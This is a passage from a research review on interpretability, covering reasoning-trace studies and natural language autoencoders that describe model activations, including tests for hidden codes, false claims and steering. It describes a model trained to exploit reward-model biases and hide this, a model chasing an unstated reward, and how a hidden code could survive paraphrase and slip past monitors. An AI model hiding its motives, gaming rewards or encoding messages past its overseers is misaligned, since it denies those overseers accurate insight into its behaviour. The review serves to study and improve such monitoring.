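| Path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Path and its own trace | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
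| Path and another maze's trace | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

Irrelevant traces helped about as much as correct ones, and more on the unfamiliar cave-like mazes. When models trained on swapped traces produced a correct path, the trace before it was never valid. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. Fine-tuning a larger pretrained model, Qwen3 8B, gave broadly similar results.

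They also gave the models further training that rewarded only correct paths. For a model trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, this raised accuracy on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results show that a trace can be useful in training without describing a solution to the problem. They don't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores what it writes, because the researchers changed the training data, not the text that a finished model reads before answering. If a model learned the swapped data perfectly, its traces would be unrelated to the maze, so the improvement would have to come from something else, perhaps the extra computation that a longer text allows. A model trained on correct traces could still be using their content.

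The validity check is also very strict, because one illegal operation makes a whole trace invalid and traces can run to thousands of tokens. Even so, on familiar mazes, 97.7% of the correct paths from the model trained on correct traces followed a fully valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues say only that traces don't need to have a meaning people can interpret, which leaves open that some do. They also think it unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring, but a study of training data can't support that conclusion by itself.

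Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, worked with a much larger model that could already do mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained it on 4,618 long traces from another model, damaged in various ways, and averaged its accuracy over four sets of competition-style problems:

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.7% |
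| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

They conclude that the structure of the traces matters far more than the content of individual steps. The model trained on shuffled steps opened more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

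Correct traces improved accuracy by only 9.6 points, and traces with wrong answers lost a third of that gain (3.2 points), so whether the effect of wrong content is small depends on the comparison. The scores are also noisy. Removing 20% of the sentences with words like "wait" gave 62.3% accuracy, but removing 50% gave 65.9%, so a difference of three or four points may be chance. Shuffling a third of the steps also gave 62.3%, no worse than some of the changes to content. The evidence that structure matters therefore comes from the heavier structural changes, which lowered accuracy by ten points or more. Accuracy probably collapsed when every digit was random because the model learned to write random digits in its answers too.

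In the maze study, whole traces from other problems helped, but here steps from other problems did harm. One difference is that a swapped maze trace keeps its steps in their original order, whereas a trace assembled from many problems has no order to learn. Another is that the maze models started with no ability to solve their problems, while Qwen could already solve more than half of its problems, so bad examples could damage that ability.

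For some tasks, the numbers in a trace matter most. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that removing everything except numbers and symbols from traces for tasks such as long multiplication had little effect on performance. Often an entire number could also be replaced with one special token, though this worked less well for large numbers. These findings fit the random-digit results if Qwen learned from its training traces how to organise a long attempt, then wrote correct numbers of its own when solving a new problem.

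*State over Tokens* (2025) suggests interpreting such results by distinguishing reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens read as English. Tokens could carry the state well even if their English meaning was wrong. The maze experiments show that researchers can produce a model whose traces are invalid but whose answers are right. To find out whether another model is like this, they would have to edit its traces.

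### Rewriting activation descriptions

Hidden codes are a more direct worry for NLAs because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together and could develop a private language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs by rewriting descriptions and measuring the change in FVE.

Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points each caused only a small drop. The drop didn't grow during training, although one would expect it to if a code were developing. The French translation replaces nearly all the ordinary words, so a code based on choosing one English synonym over another would be unlikely to survive it.

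Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially, possibly more late in training. One summarised the description in two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count these drops as clear evidence of a code, because both rewrites remove content.

Contradictory claims can all be informative. The description of the rhyming couplet quotes several incompatible versions of the next line, most of which involve a rabbit. An editor who kept only one version would make the description more coherent but remove much of the emphasis on rabbits. The larger loss late in training could mean the verbalizer was including more such content, or that it was developing a code. Deleting the same number of claims at random would help distinguish these explanations, since it would remove a similar amount of content without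 making the text more coherent.

### Measuring the damage as an angle

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using 60 conversations. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrote each description. Light rewrites changed only the vocabulary, while heavy ones also changed the sentence structure.

Let $R$ be the reconstructor, $z$ the original description, $z'$ the rewrite and $w$ the description of a different conversation. The damage is the angle by which the rewrite moves the reconstruction, divided by the angle between the reconstructions of $z$ and $w$:

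$$\text{damage}=\frac{\angle\bigl(R(z),R(z')\bigr)}{\angle\bigl(R(z),R(w)\bigr)}$$

Damage is 0 if the reconstruction didn't move and 1 if it moved as far as it would have if the verbalizer had described another conversation. The median paraphrase caused damage of 0.021. Shuffling the words of the original description caused damage of 0.152, about seven times as much.

It is tempting to read 0.021 as "2.1% of the content was in the wording", but the measure doesn't support that. For one thing, the result depends on the scale. Suppose a rewrite moves a reconstruction by 2 degrees and another conversation's description is 40 degrees away. The damage is 2/40, or 0.05. On the scale of squared distance, which the FVE uses, the same rewrite covers a much smaller fraction of the gap:

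$$\frac{1-\cos 2^\circ}{1-\cos 40^\circ}\approx 0.0026$$

Neither figure measures the share of information lost. The comparison text isn't a true zero either, because descriptions of different conversations share a format and much of their vocabulary. Denamganaï therefore recommends using the measure only to compare one kind of edit with another.

Denamganaï predicted substantial damage from paraphrasing, on the theory that models trained together adopt arbitrary conventions. The low median is evidence against a strong private vocabulary. In a further test, the reconstructor had to pick the activation that matched each description from a set of 40. It succeeded 91.7% of the time both before and after paraphrasing.

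Denamganaï found a smaller effect when comparing the paraphrases with word substitutions to which the verbalizer itself assigned high probability. With the amount of rewording held equal, the outside model's paraphrases did 0.073 more damage (standard error 0.034). This is consistent with some private convention in the choice of words, although the result is only just statistically significant.

Denamganaï infers from the shuffled-word result that any private convention mostly concerns word order. But shuffling words also destroys ordinary meaning. "The user corrects the assistant" and "the assistant corrects the user" contain the same words, and a reconstructor that relied on ordinary English meaning would treat them differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues moved whole bullet points, which leaves each sentence intact, and found little loss. It may be more surprising that word shuffling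 did so little damage. Even a scrambled description gave a reconstruction much closer to the original than to one from another conversation, so the reconstructor must draw a lot of information from which words appear, regardless of their order.

The median doesn't reflect the worst cases. About 5% of paraphrases scored above 0.25, higher than the typical shuffled description, although a language-model judge considered them to have the same meaning as the originals. With 60 conversations, this is only a handful of texts. Denamganaï reports that reading the paraphrases doesn't reveal which ones will score badly, so a person who tidied up a description before passing it on couldn't tell whether they had made it worse.

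### Codes that a paraphrase can miss

A paraphrase tests only the words it changes. A rewriter usually keeps names, numbers and technical terms, and in one of Denamganaï's examples it also kept both quotations. The verbalizer could encode a hidden signal in any of these. Quotations are a plausible place for one, since many quotations in NLA descriptions are invented and the verbalizer can vary them.

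Denamganaï's rewriter also comes from the same model as the verbalizer, Qwen2.5-7B. The rewriter was not involved in the NLA's training, but the two may share tendencies and associations from their earlier training. A paraphrase from an unrelated model would be a stronger test.

Changing the reconstructor is another way to look for a private language. Denamganaï describes an experiment by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor reads descriptions from another model's verbalizer. The descriptions were still usable, but the swap undid the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from joint training. The new reconstructor could not have used a language that only the original pair could use, so much of the information must be in a form that different models can read. The loss could come from private conventions or from differences between the models.

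Even a perfect paraphrase can't remove a code that depends on the meaning of the text. Suppose a verbalizer mentions the weather whenever the model detects signs that it is being tested. Every paraphrase and the French translation would still mention the weather. The reconstructor could use this signal, but a person would see only an irrelevant remark. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* likewise acknowledges that even very strong paraphrasing of reasoning traces doesn't guarantee that a model has no hidden code.

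A false claim can survive a paraphrase. If a description wrongly mentions the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, its French translation will too. In Denamganaï's experiments, replacing one claim with a false one typically increased the reconstruction error less than a light paraphrase that kept every claim did.

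## Replacing true claims with false ones in activation descriptions

If a false claim damages a reconstruction less than a light paraphrase does, a good reconstruction is weak evidence that every claim in a description is true. The reconstruction score can help people who use NLAs to check models choose between two accounts of what a model is thinking only if the score is reliably better for the true account than for a similar false one.

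### A lineup of descriptions

Denamganaï tested this with lineups. Each one contains the description that the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B wrote for an activation near the end of a conversation, along with up to eight alternatives. The reconstructor $R$ turns each description $c$ into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between that list and the true activation $h$:

$$\text{score}(c)=\cos\angle\bigl(R(c),h\bigr)$$

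The original description wins a comparison if it scores higher than the alternative, so it would win half of the comparisons by chance.

When the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations, the original description won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model write alternatives that changed one claim in the original, kept its grammar, length and structure, and left 96% to 98% of the text unchanged. Against these, the original won only 60.2% of comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result could be due to chance.

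The text was still usable with the false claims in it. When the reconstructor had to match a description to one of 40 activations, it succeeded 94.9% of the time with the edited descriptions and 95.0% with the originals.

There are some signs that the score weakly favors true claims. Denamganaï also replaced single words mechanically, for example with words from other conversations' descriptions, without trying to make any particular claim false. Six versions of this test gave win rates between 48.0% and 50.9%. Denamganaï had predicted that fluent false claims would be harder to reject than these substitutions, but they were slightly easier, by 14.5 points in the most direct comparison (p = 0.048). This difference is too small and uncertain to justify using the score to check a single claim.

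Descriptions with two or four false claims were no easier to reject, with win rates between 56.4% and 64.4% across all three versions. But the rewriting model usually changed only one or two words, regardless of how many claims it was supposed to falsify, so this is a poor test of descriptions with many errors.

### Why one false word barely registers

One description makes nine claims, including that the user is asking about trademark compliance. Its false version changes only "trademark" to "copyright". A light paraphrase of the description changes four words and keeps all nine claims. On average across the conversations, one false claim increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

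The reason is geometric. The reconstruction of an original description is already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees. If it moved directly away from the true activation, the error would grow to 23.6 degrees. But Denamganaï found that it moves almost at right angles to the existing error (87.8 degrees on average). For angles this small, Pythagoras' theorem gives a good approximation of the new error:

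$$\sqrt{22^2+1.6^2}\approx 22.06$$

Similarly, a ship 22 kilometres from a harbour that sails 1.6 kilometres at right angles to the direction of the harbour ends up only about 60 metres farther away.

Sideways movement is common in spaces with many dimensions, because two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. These activations have 3,584 dimensions, so a very slight tilt can decide a comparison. If the 1.6-degree move leans just over two degrees towards the true activation, it cancels the 0.06-degree increase, and the false description comes closer to the true activation than the original description did.

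Using a description of another conversation adds 23.86 degrees to the error, about 400 times as much as replacing a true claim with a false one. So the score can identify the right conversation every time and still be nearly useless for checking a single word.

The geometry also suggests why training does so little to correct false claims. Increasing the angle from 22 to 22.06 degrees raises the squared error that an NLA trains on by about half a percent, from 0.1456 to 0.1464. The verbalizer therefore gains very little by writing "trademark" instead of "copyright", and other differences between two descriptions can easily obscure that gain.

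Denamganaï conjectures that this is a general problem. Suppose the original's advantage in score averages $\mu$ and varies around that average according to a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, its win rate is

$$\Phi(\mu/\sigma)\le \tfrac12+\frac{\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

If the reconstructor responds smoothly to changes in wording, $\mu$ must be small when only 2% of the words differ, so the win rate must be close to one half. In this model, a win rate of 60.2% means $\mu$ is only about a quarter of $\sigma$. The win rate could be much higher if the reconstructor were unusually sensitive to the words that make a claim true or false, but ordinary NLA training doesn't directly teach this sensitivity because it never compares a true description with a false one of the same activation.

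### What the lineups leave open

The lineup test assumes that the original description is true, but Lek and colleagues found no support in the text for most of this NLA's claims. Some of the lineups may therefore compare one false claim with another, which would pull the win rate towards 50%. The 60.2% figure could therefore understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. Repeating the test using only original claims that someone has checked against the conversation would show how much this matters.

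Denamganaï used a language-model judge to check whether each one-claim edit had changed the meaning. The judge confirmed a change in only 48% of the edits, and the main result uses only those. This excluded harmless substitutions such as "advantages" for "benefits".

The test covers one released NLA and only those claims that an auditor can check by reading the conversation, such as whether a user asked about trademarks. Claims about what the model plans or intends are more important and harder to check, and the reconstructor might do better or worse on them.

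Denamganaï treats the result as an upper limit on what a human reader could do, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and its score uses the true activation, which a person never sees. That may be too strong, since the cosine score may discard useful information in the reconstruction. In a related test, a small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output distinguished original descriptions from cosmetically altered ones 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the cosine score. Denamganaï has not yet tried the classifier on false claims.

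### An NLA that starts from falsehoods

The researchers who planted remarks about Carthage in an NLA's starting lists also tried a more drastic change. They asked Claude to write lists in which every statement was false but related to the text. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and Claude claimed that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then trained an NLA on these lists in the usual way and compared it with one trained on ordinary lists:

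| | Ordinary lists | False lists |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accurate claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false lists ended up with less than a tenth as many accurate claims, but its FVE was almost as high. Joint training made its claims only slightly more accurate. Denamganaï cites the experiment as further evidence that training for reconstruction doesn't remove false claims.

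The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a few true details are enough. Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to make everything false. The finished NLAs also quoted the ending correctly for a text about exercise that stopped mid-word at "exer". The NLA that started from false lists wrongly described the text as being about a book, but it quoted "exer" and mentioned workouts. This agrees with the deletion experiments, in which the paragraph about the current token carried most of the usable information.

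The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. Claude may invent one kind of falsehood for recipes and another for legal documents, and the reconstructor can learn which kind goes with which text. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on numbers generated by another model picks up that model's favourite animal. Both explanations could be partly right. Removing the quoted endings from both NLAs' descriptions would help to distinguish them, because if the second explanation is right, the remaining false claims should still be useful.

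Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, and the researchers used only 20,000 documents. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes accurate claims much more often, although its FVE is only about 0.61. The accuracy figures come from different graders and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that NLAs for larger models can be much more accurate, and that a higher FVE doesn't reliably indicate greater accuracy.

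### Identifying a state and describing it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that results like these follow from what a reconstruction test measures. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the model's state, but not that the description is right about what that state does.

A description might say that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words, which identifies the state, is enough to reconstruct it, the added claim about the state's role doesn't affect the score. Someone could delete that claim, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction could be just as good. Even if the claim about the role improves the reconstruction, it may do so only because its wording moves the result closer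 to the original state, and a false claim could do the same.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with tests that change the model's internal state directly. In one such test, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model internally identified Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The answer probably would not have changed this way if the analysis had been wrong about the role of Texas.

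In the deletion experiments, true claims mattered most on average, which seems to count against Šekrst and Geld. They reply that related false claims also mattered more than unrelated ones, so the reconstructor may respond only to how close a claim is to the subject of the text, and true claims are closest on average. They add that the deleted claims were all about the input text, so the experiments didn't test any claims about what the model was doing.

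The reply about the input text is stronger. Even if closeness explains the ranking, a score that tends to be better for true claims still gives a reader some information about whether a claim is true. But there is no direct evidence that this holds for claims about a model's plans or beliefs.

The argument shows that a description could reconstruct an activation well and still be wrong about its role, but it can't show how often this happens. The argument also depends on how easily the two parts of a description separate. The reconstructor began as a language model that could already distinguish softening bad news from estimating someone's social class, so it would probably produce different activations for the two descriptions. Experiments would need to test whether the true description produces an activation closer to the original.

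### Steering a model with an edited description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that descriptions are connected to what a model does next. They edit a description, run both versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference to the running model's activation. This is called steering. If $z$ is the original description and $z'$ the edited one, then

$$\Delta=R(z')-R(z),\qquad h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

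The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha=0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

This formula helps explain how an edit can barely affect the reconstruction score but still change the model's behaviour. The two reconstructions share most of their error, which cancels out in the subtraction, and the formula magnifies the small difference that remains. Two reconstructions of length 1 that are 1.6 degrees apart differ by a vector of length 0.028, and steering at $\alpha=0.5$ makes this about 18 times as long relative to the activation. The factor of 18 is based on the small edits in the lineup test. The steering experiments on Claude changed more words, so they may have needed less magnification.

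In the rhyming couplet experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every element of the rabbit rhyme, for example replacing "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But only about half of the attempts worked, and some completions were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

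They also tried replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, a more direct test than adding a magnified difference. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had found the rhyme plan. The Opus NLA may therefore have been trained at a layer where changing the plan had less effect.

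Another problem with the couplet experiment is that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula and changed mentions of "reward" to "penalty". They then steered the model with the difference between the vectors for the original and edited descriptions, averaged over five descriptions. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions.

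The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. The edit replaced the idea of a reward with that of a penalty, without naming the answer the model should give, so it is better evidence that the vector carries meaning than the rhyme is. However, the original behaviour was fragile. Small changes to the prompt affected how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to be reproducible through Anthropic's public interface.

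Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the description captured what Opus 4.6 believed about the reward before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading: the vector carries the content of the edit into the model, and Opus 4.6 may have responded as it would have if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalised. On this reading, the experiment shows that the state influences the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards a certain answer.

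The weaker reading fits the evidence better because the experiment compared the edited description with a random vector, but not with the same edit to a false description. Suppose an NLA's description wrongly stated that a model expected a reward for even numbers, and someone changed "reward" to "penalty". If the resulting vector steered the model as well as one from an edited true description, successful steering would be poor evidence that the original description was true.

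### Adding and removing doubt

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a larger steering test with edits in both directions. The study's NLA describes activations of Qwen3-1.7B at the paragraph breaks in its reasoning traces. These descriptions usually end with a prediction of what comes next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one of two fixed predictions, either that the model would probably write "Wait, let me double-check that" or that it would continue the derivation.

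The test used 200 breaks before ordinary paragraphs and 200 before paragraphs that began with "Wait". Vitenko steered the model once at each break, at a strength of 0.25, and measured how often the first sentence of the next paragraph contained a word or phrase that expresses doubt:

| Vector added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
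| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Both edits had the intended effect where doubt had room to rise or fall. The doubt edit made doubt four times as common at ordinary breaks, and the continuation edit reduced it before "Wait". Random vectors had little effect in either place. The edits used a low strength because even the control edits suppressed doubt at higher strengths.

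The doubt edit has the same weakness as the mouse edit, since "Wait" appears in the text and also counts as a sign of doubt. The continuation edit is more convincing because it removed doubt without naming it.

The results don't show that the descriptions were accurate. On reasoning traces, the NLA's FVE was only 0.304. In one description, the NLA correctly described the model as having found a contradiction but quoted a sentence that wasn't in the trace. Edits can therefore steer a model even when the description is partly false and the reconstruction is poor. Vitenko also notes that the study didn't test whether handwritten text would work without the NLA's description. If handwritten text worked alone, the effect would come from the reconstructor's ability to turn English into activations, and the verbalizer's account of the model's state would be unnecessary.

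Other data from the study show more directly that the descriptions carried information about what the model was about to write. Before a paragraph that began with "Wait", 43.6% of descriptions contained that word, compared with 1.7% before a paragraph with no sign of doubt.

Vitenko also averaged the continuation edits from 35 points in one trace and added the resulting vector throughout other responses. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, this shortened the responses by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Reversing the vector added doubt, as expected. But a vector averaged from the doubt edits did not add doubt, even though single doubt edits had worked. An edit's effect at one point therefore does not reliably predict its effect across a whole response.

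Šekrst and Geld suggest using edits like these as a routine check, changing a claim about what a state does to see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and readers should treat the claim as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld would also report the identifying and descriptive parts of each description separately.

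This would be a useful filter, but a claim that passes could still be false, for the reason Šekrst and Geld give in their weaker reading of the reward experiment. The check would be stronger if the experimenter made the same edit to a description known to be false and compared the effects. It also needs a threshold for what counts as a change, because even a one-word edit changes the reconstruction slightly.

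### Comparing rival claims during training

Denamganaï proposes adding comparisons between true and false descriptions to the training. One standard way to do this is a hinge loss. Let $s(c,h)$ be the score for how well description $c$ matches activation $h$. If $c_0$ is true and $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are false, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\;\gamma-s(c_0,h)+\max_k s(c_k,h)\bigr)$$

The loss is zero only if the true description scores at least the margin $\gamma$ higher than every false one. In the trademark example, errors of 22 and 22.06 degrees correspond to scores of about 0.9272 and 0.9268. With a margin of 0.05, the loss would be 0.0496, almost as large as if the two descriptions had tied. Training on this loss would push the NLA strongly to separate them, which ordinary training doesn't do.

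Denamganaï has not yet trained an NLA this way. Doing so would require descriptions known to be true or false, which are fairly easy to get for claims about a conversation but not for claims about what a model intends. One proposed solution is to create the internal state artificially, for example by steering a model towards a particular personality without changing the conversation, and then use that personality as the known answer. Researchers would still need to check independently that the steering had worked.

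*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method on a different kind of verbalizer, a model meant to write out the text that produced an activation. Such a model can be too vague or invent details. If the text says that Carl Reiner hosted an awards ceremony, the model might write only that a ceremony took place, or it might name the wrong host.

To reduce both kinds of error, the researchers sample eight descriptions of each activation. Another model sees only one description at a time and tries to answer two questions, one about the general meaning and one about a detail. The reward combines the quality of those answers with how well the names and numbers match the original text. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the better descriptions and less likely to produce the worse ones.

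For activations from Llama 3.1 8B, four rounds of this training raised the score for general meaning from 0.415 to 0.593 and the score for details from 0.500 to 0.624. Training the model to imitate the better attempts helped only a little, so the comparison with worse attempts seems to matter. But the training also raised the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats, from 0.6% to 28.4%. Because the reward measures how well the output matches the input text, it can't be used to train the verbalizer to report correctly what the model was doing with that text.

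### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing instead added a reward for true claims to the end of ordinary NLA training. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the text up to the activation, along with four possible continuations, and gives each description a score $s$ from 1 to 9. It checks claims about the text against the text itself and claims about what comes next against the continuations. The extra reward is

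$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4},\qquad \beta=0.0213$$

A score of 9 adds 0.0213 to the reward, a score of 5 adds nothing and a score of 1 subtracts 0.0213. The researchers chose $\beta$ so that the judge's scores accounted for roughly half of the variation in the total reward. Training compares descriptions of the same activation and favours those with the highest total reward.

The descriptions became vague when the researchers penalised false claims throughout training. In one example, the source text was a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned student groups at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained against false claims from the start described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is more accurate but would fit many other notices.

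Denamganaï measures a claim's informativeness as $-\log_2\mu$ bits, where $\mu$ is the fraction of all activations it is true of. A claim true of one activation in a hundred carries about 6.6 bits, while one true of one in a million carries about 20. The vague description loses information because it is true of more activations. A verbalizer that only has to avoid false claims can succeed by writing things that are true of almost everything.

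A final phase of only 50 rounds made the claims more accurate and mostly avoided this problem. Claude's ratings of the descriptions on a vagueness scale went from 3.2 to 3.6. The judge is also instructed to give almost no credit for statements that are true but contain very little information.

The same instructions give no credit or penalty for claims the judge can't check, explicitly including claims about the model's inner state. A description could therefore score well for accurate claims about the text while being wrong about what the model believes or intends.

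## Whether an activation description reports the model or only its input

An auditor who reads a description of a model's activation usually also has the input text. A description that only repeats what that text is about can be accurate, and can be enough to reconstruct the activation well, without telling the auditor anything new.

Suppose a model processes a statement that a patient's pain begins after fatty meals, and the activation description mentions gallstones. The model may have inferred gallstones, or the verbalizer may have recovered the words about fatty meals from the activation (text inversion) and added the diagnosis from its own medical knowledge. In an NLA, the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so it would also have learned the link between fatty meals and gallstones.

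### Controls from other verbalizers

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods older than NLAs. LIT trains a model to answer questions about the activations of a whole text. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a model that has not been trained for the task. Earlier researchers had scored both on questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the same language model was given the text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 64% over six sets of questions, and Patchscopes averaged 38%.

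To test for text inversion, researchers trained another model to reconstruct the input from its activations, then had Llama answer from the reconstructed text alone. This matched or beat LIT on four of the six sets. Text inversion could therefore explain most of LIT's right answers, but perhaps not all, since the reconstructed text did worse on questions about athletes.

Testing whether a description draws on the verbalizer's own knowledge requires facts that the verbalizer doesn't have. Li and colleagues invented people, taught a copy of Llama their biographies, and asked the verbalizer, LIT, about them. When each person's country fitted their name, LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names didn't indicate the country, it got 3% right, and when they made up both the names and the facts, it got none right. On the shuffled version, LIT's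 answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the facts the model had learned.

They also reversed the test by teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer and not to the model under study. LIT then gave those facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so the lowest figures could come from guessing, but the highest probably don't.

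The failures on made-up people are harder to interpret, because the activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form. In a related test, a simple probe trained on such activations found the right answer only 18% to 38% of the time. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Activation Oracles*, that their oracles, which answer questions about activations, recovered biographical facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that weren't in its input. A verbalizer can therefore answer from its own knowledge, but it doesn't always do so.

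*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tests these oracles more strictly. About 600,000 of the oracles' million training examples ask for words near a given position, which directly rewards text inversion. Jakkli and colleagues therefore compared activations from identical phrases in two versions of a problem. One version stated that a swimming pool was 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, and the other gave only its area. For neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to", they asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

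This test assumes that the model represents its confusion at those particular words, and it may not do so at such bland phrases. But the oracle also did badly in another control, where it answered questions on topics that Chinese models avoid as well or better when it received no activations. Jakkli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation of an oracle include tasks on which text inversion can't help and a run without activations.

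### How the problem affects NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the input. They point out that an NLA can't copy its whole input, because the descriptions are shorter than many of the texts. That is only partly reassuring, since a few recent phrases may be enough for the reconstructor. They also acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't contain.

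NLAs have an advantage over oracles in that nobody asks them leading questions. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess, so an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence. NLAs produced such mentions for an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions named that language well before the reply and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language.

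Text inversion is a poor explanation for this because the prompts were in English. The verbalizer's own knowledge is harder to rule out, since a verbalizer made from a similar version of Claude could have learned the same bad association.

The same doubt affects a test in which AI agents audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included fake documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could discover the motive without access to the training data, and some of the NLA's descriptions named the Oxford study.

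The researchers built this NLA from the altered Haiku, so the verbalizer had also learned the content of the fake documents. The activations still seem to have mattered, because explanations from NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned may not care whether the information came from the verbalizer or the activation, but it must come from the activation to show what the model was representing at a certain word.

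### Secret words

Torrielli and colleagues ran a test that controls for both text inversion and the verbalizer's knowledge. They used versions of four open models that had learned to hint at a secret word (*moon*, *ship* or *snow*) but never say it. The NLAs came from the original models, so their verbalizers had never learned the secrets. Torrielli and colleagues then compared descriptions at positions where all three versions of a model were reading exactly the same text:

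| Model | Names its own secret word | Names another version's word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The text and the verbalizer were the same for each version, so the difference must come from the activations. With Llama, the word appeared more often in descriptions of the user's message (21%) than in those of the model's reply (15%), so it was readable before the model had written any hint.

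One of the prompts asks for "the secret word in this text". At the same token, the descriptions for three versions of Gemma 3 12B mention different things: trivia about the moon for one, the "opposite of a boat" for another, and vocabulary about snow and ice for the third. None of this is true of the prompt. The verbalizer presents something about the model as if it were a fact about the text, and a grader who checked the description against the text would call it a confabulation. Some of the unsupported claims in other studies could therefore be reports about the model, although nobody knows how many.

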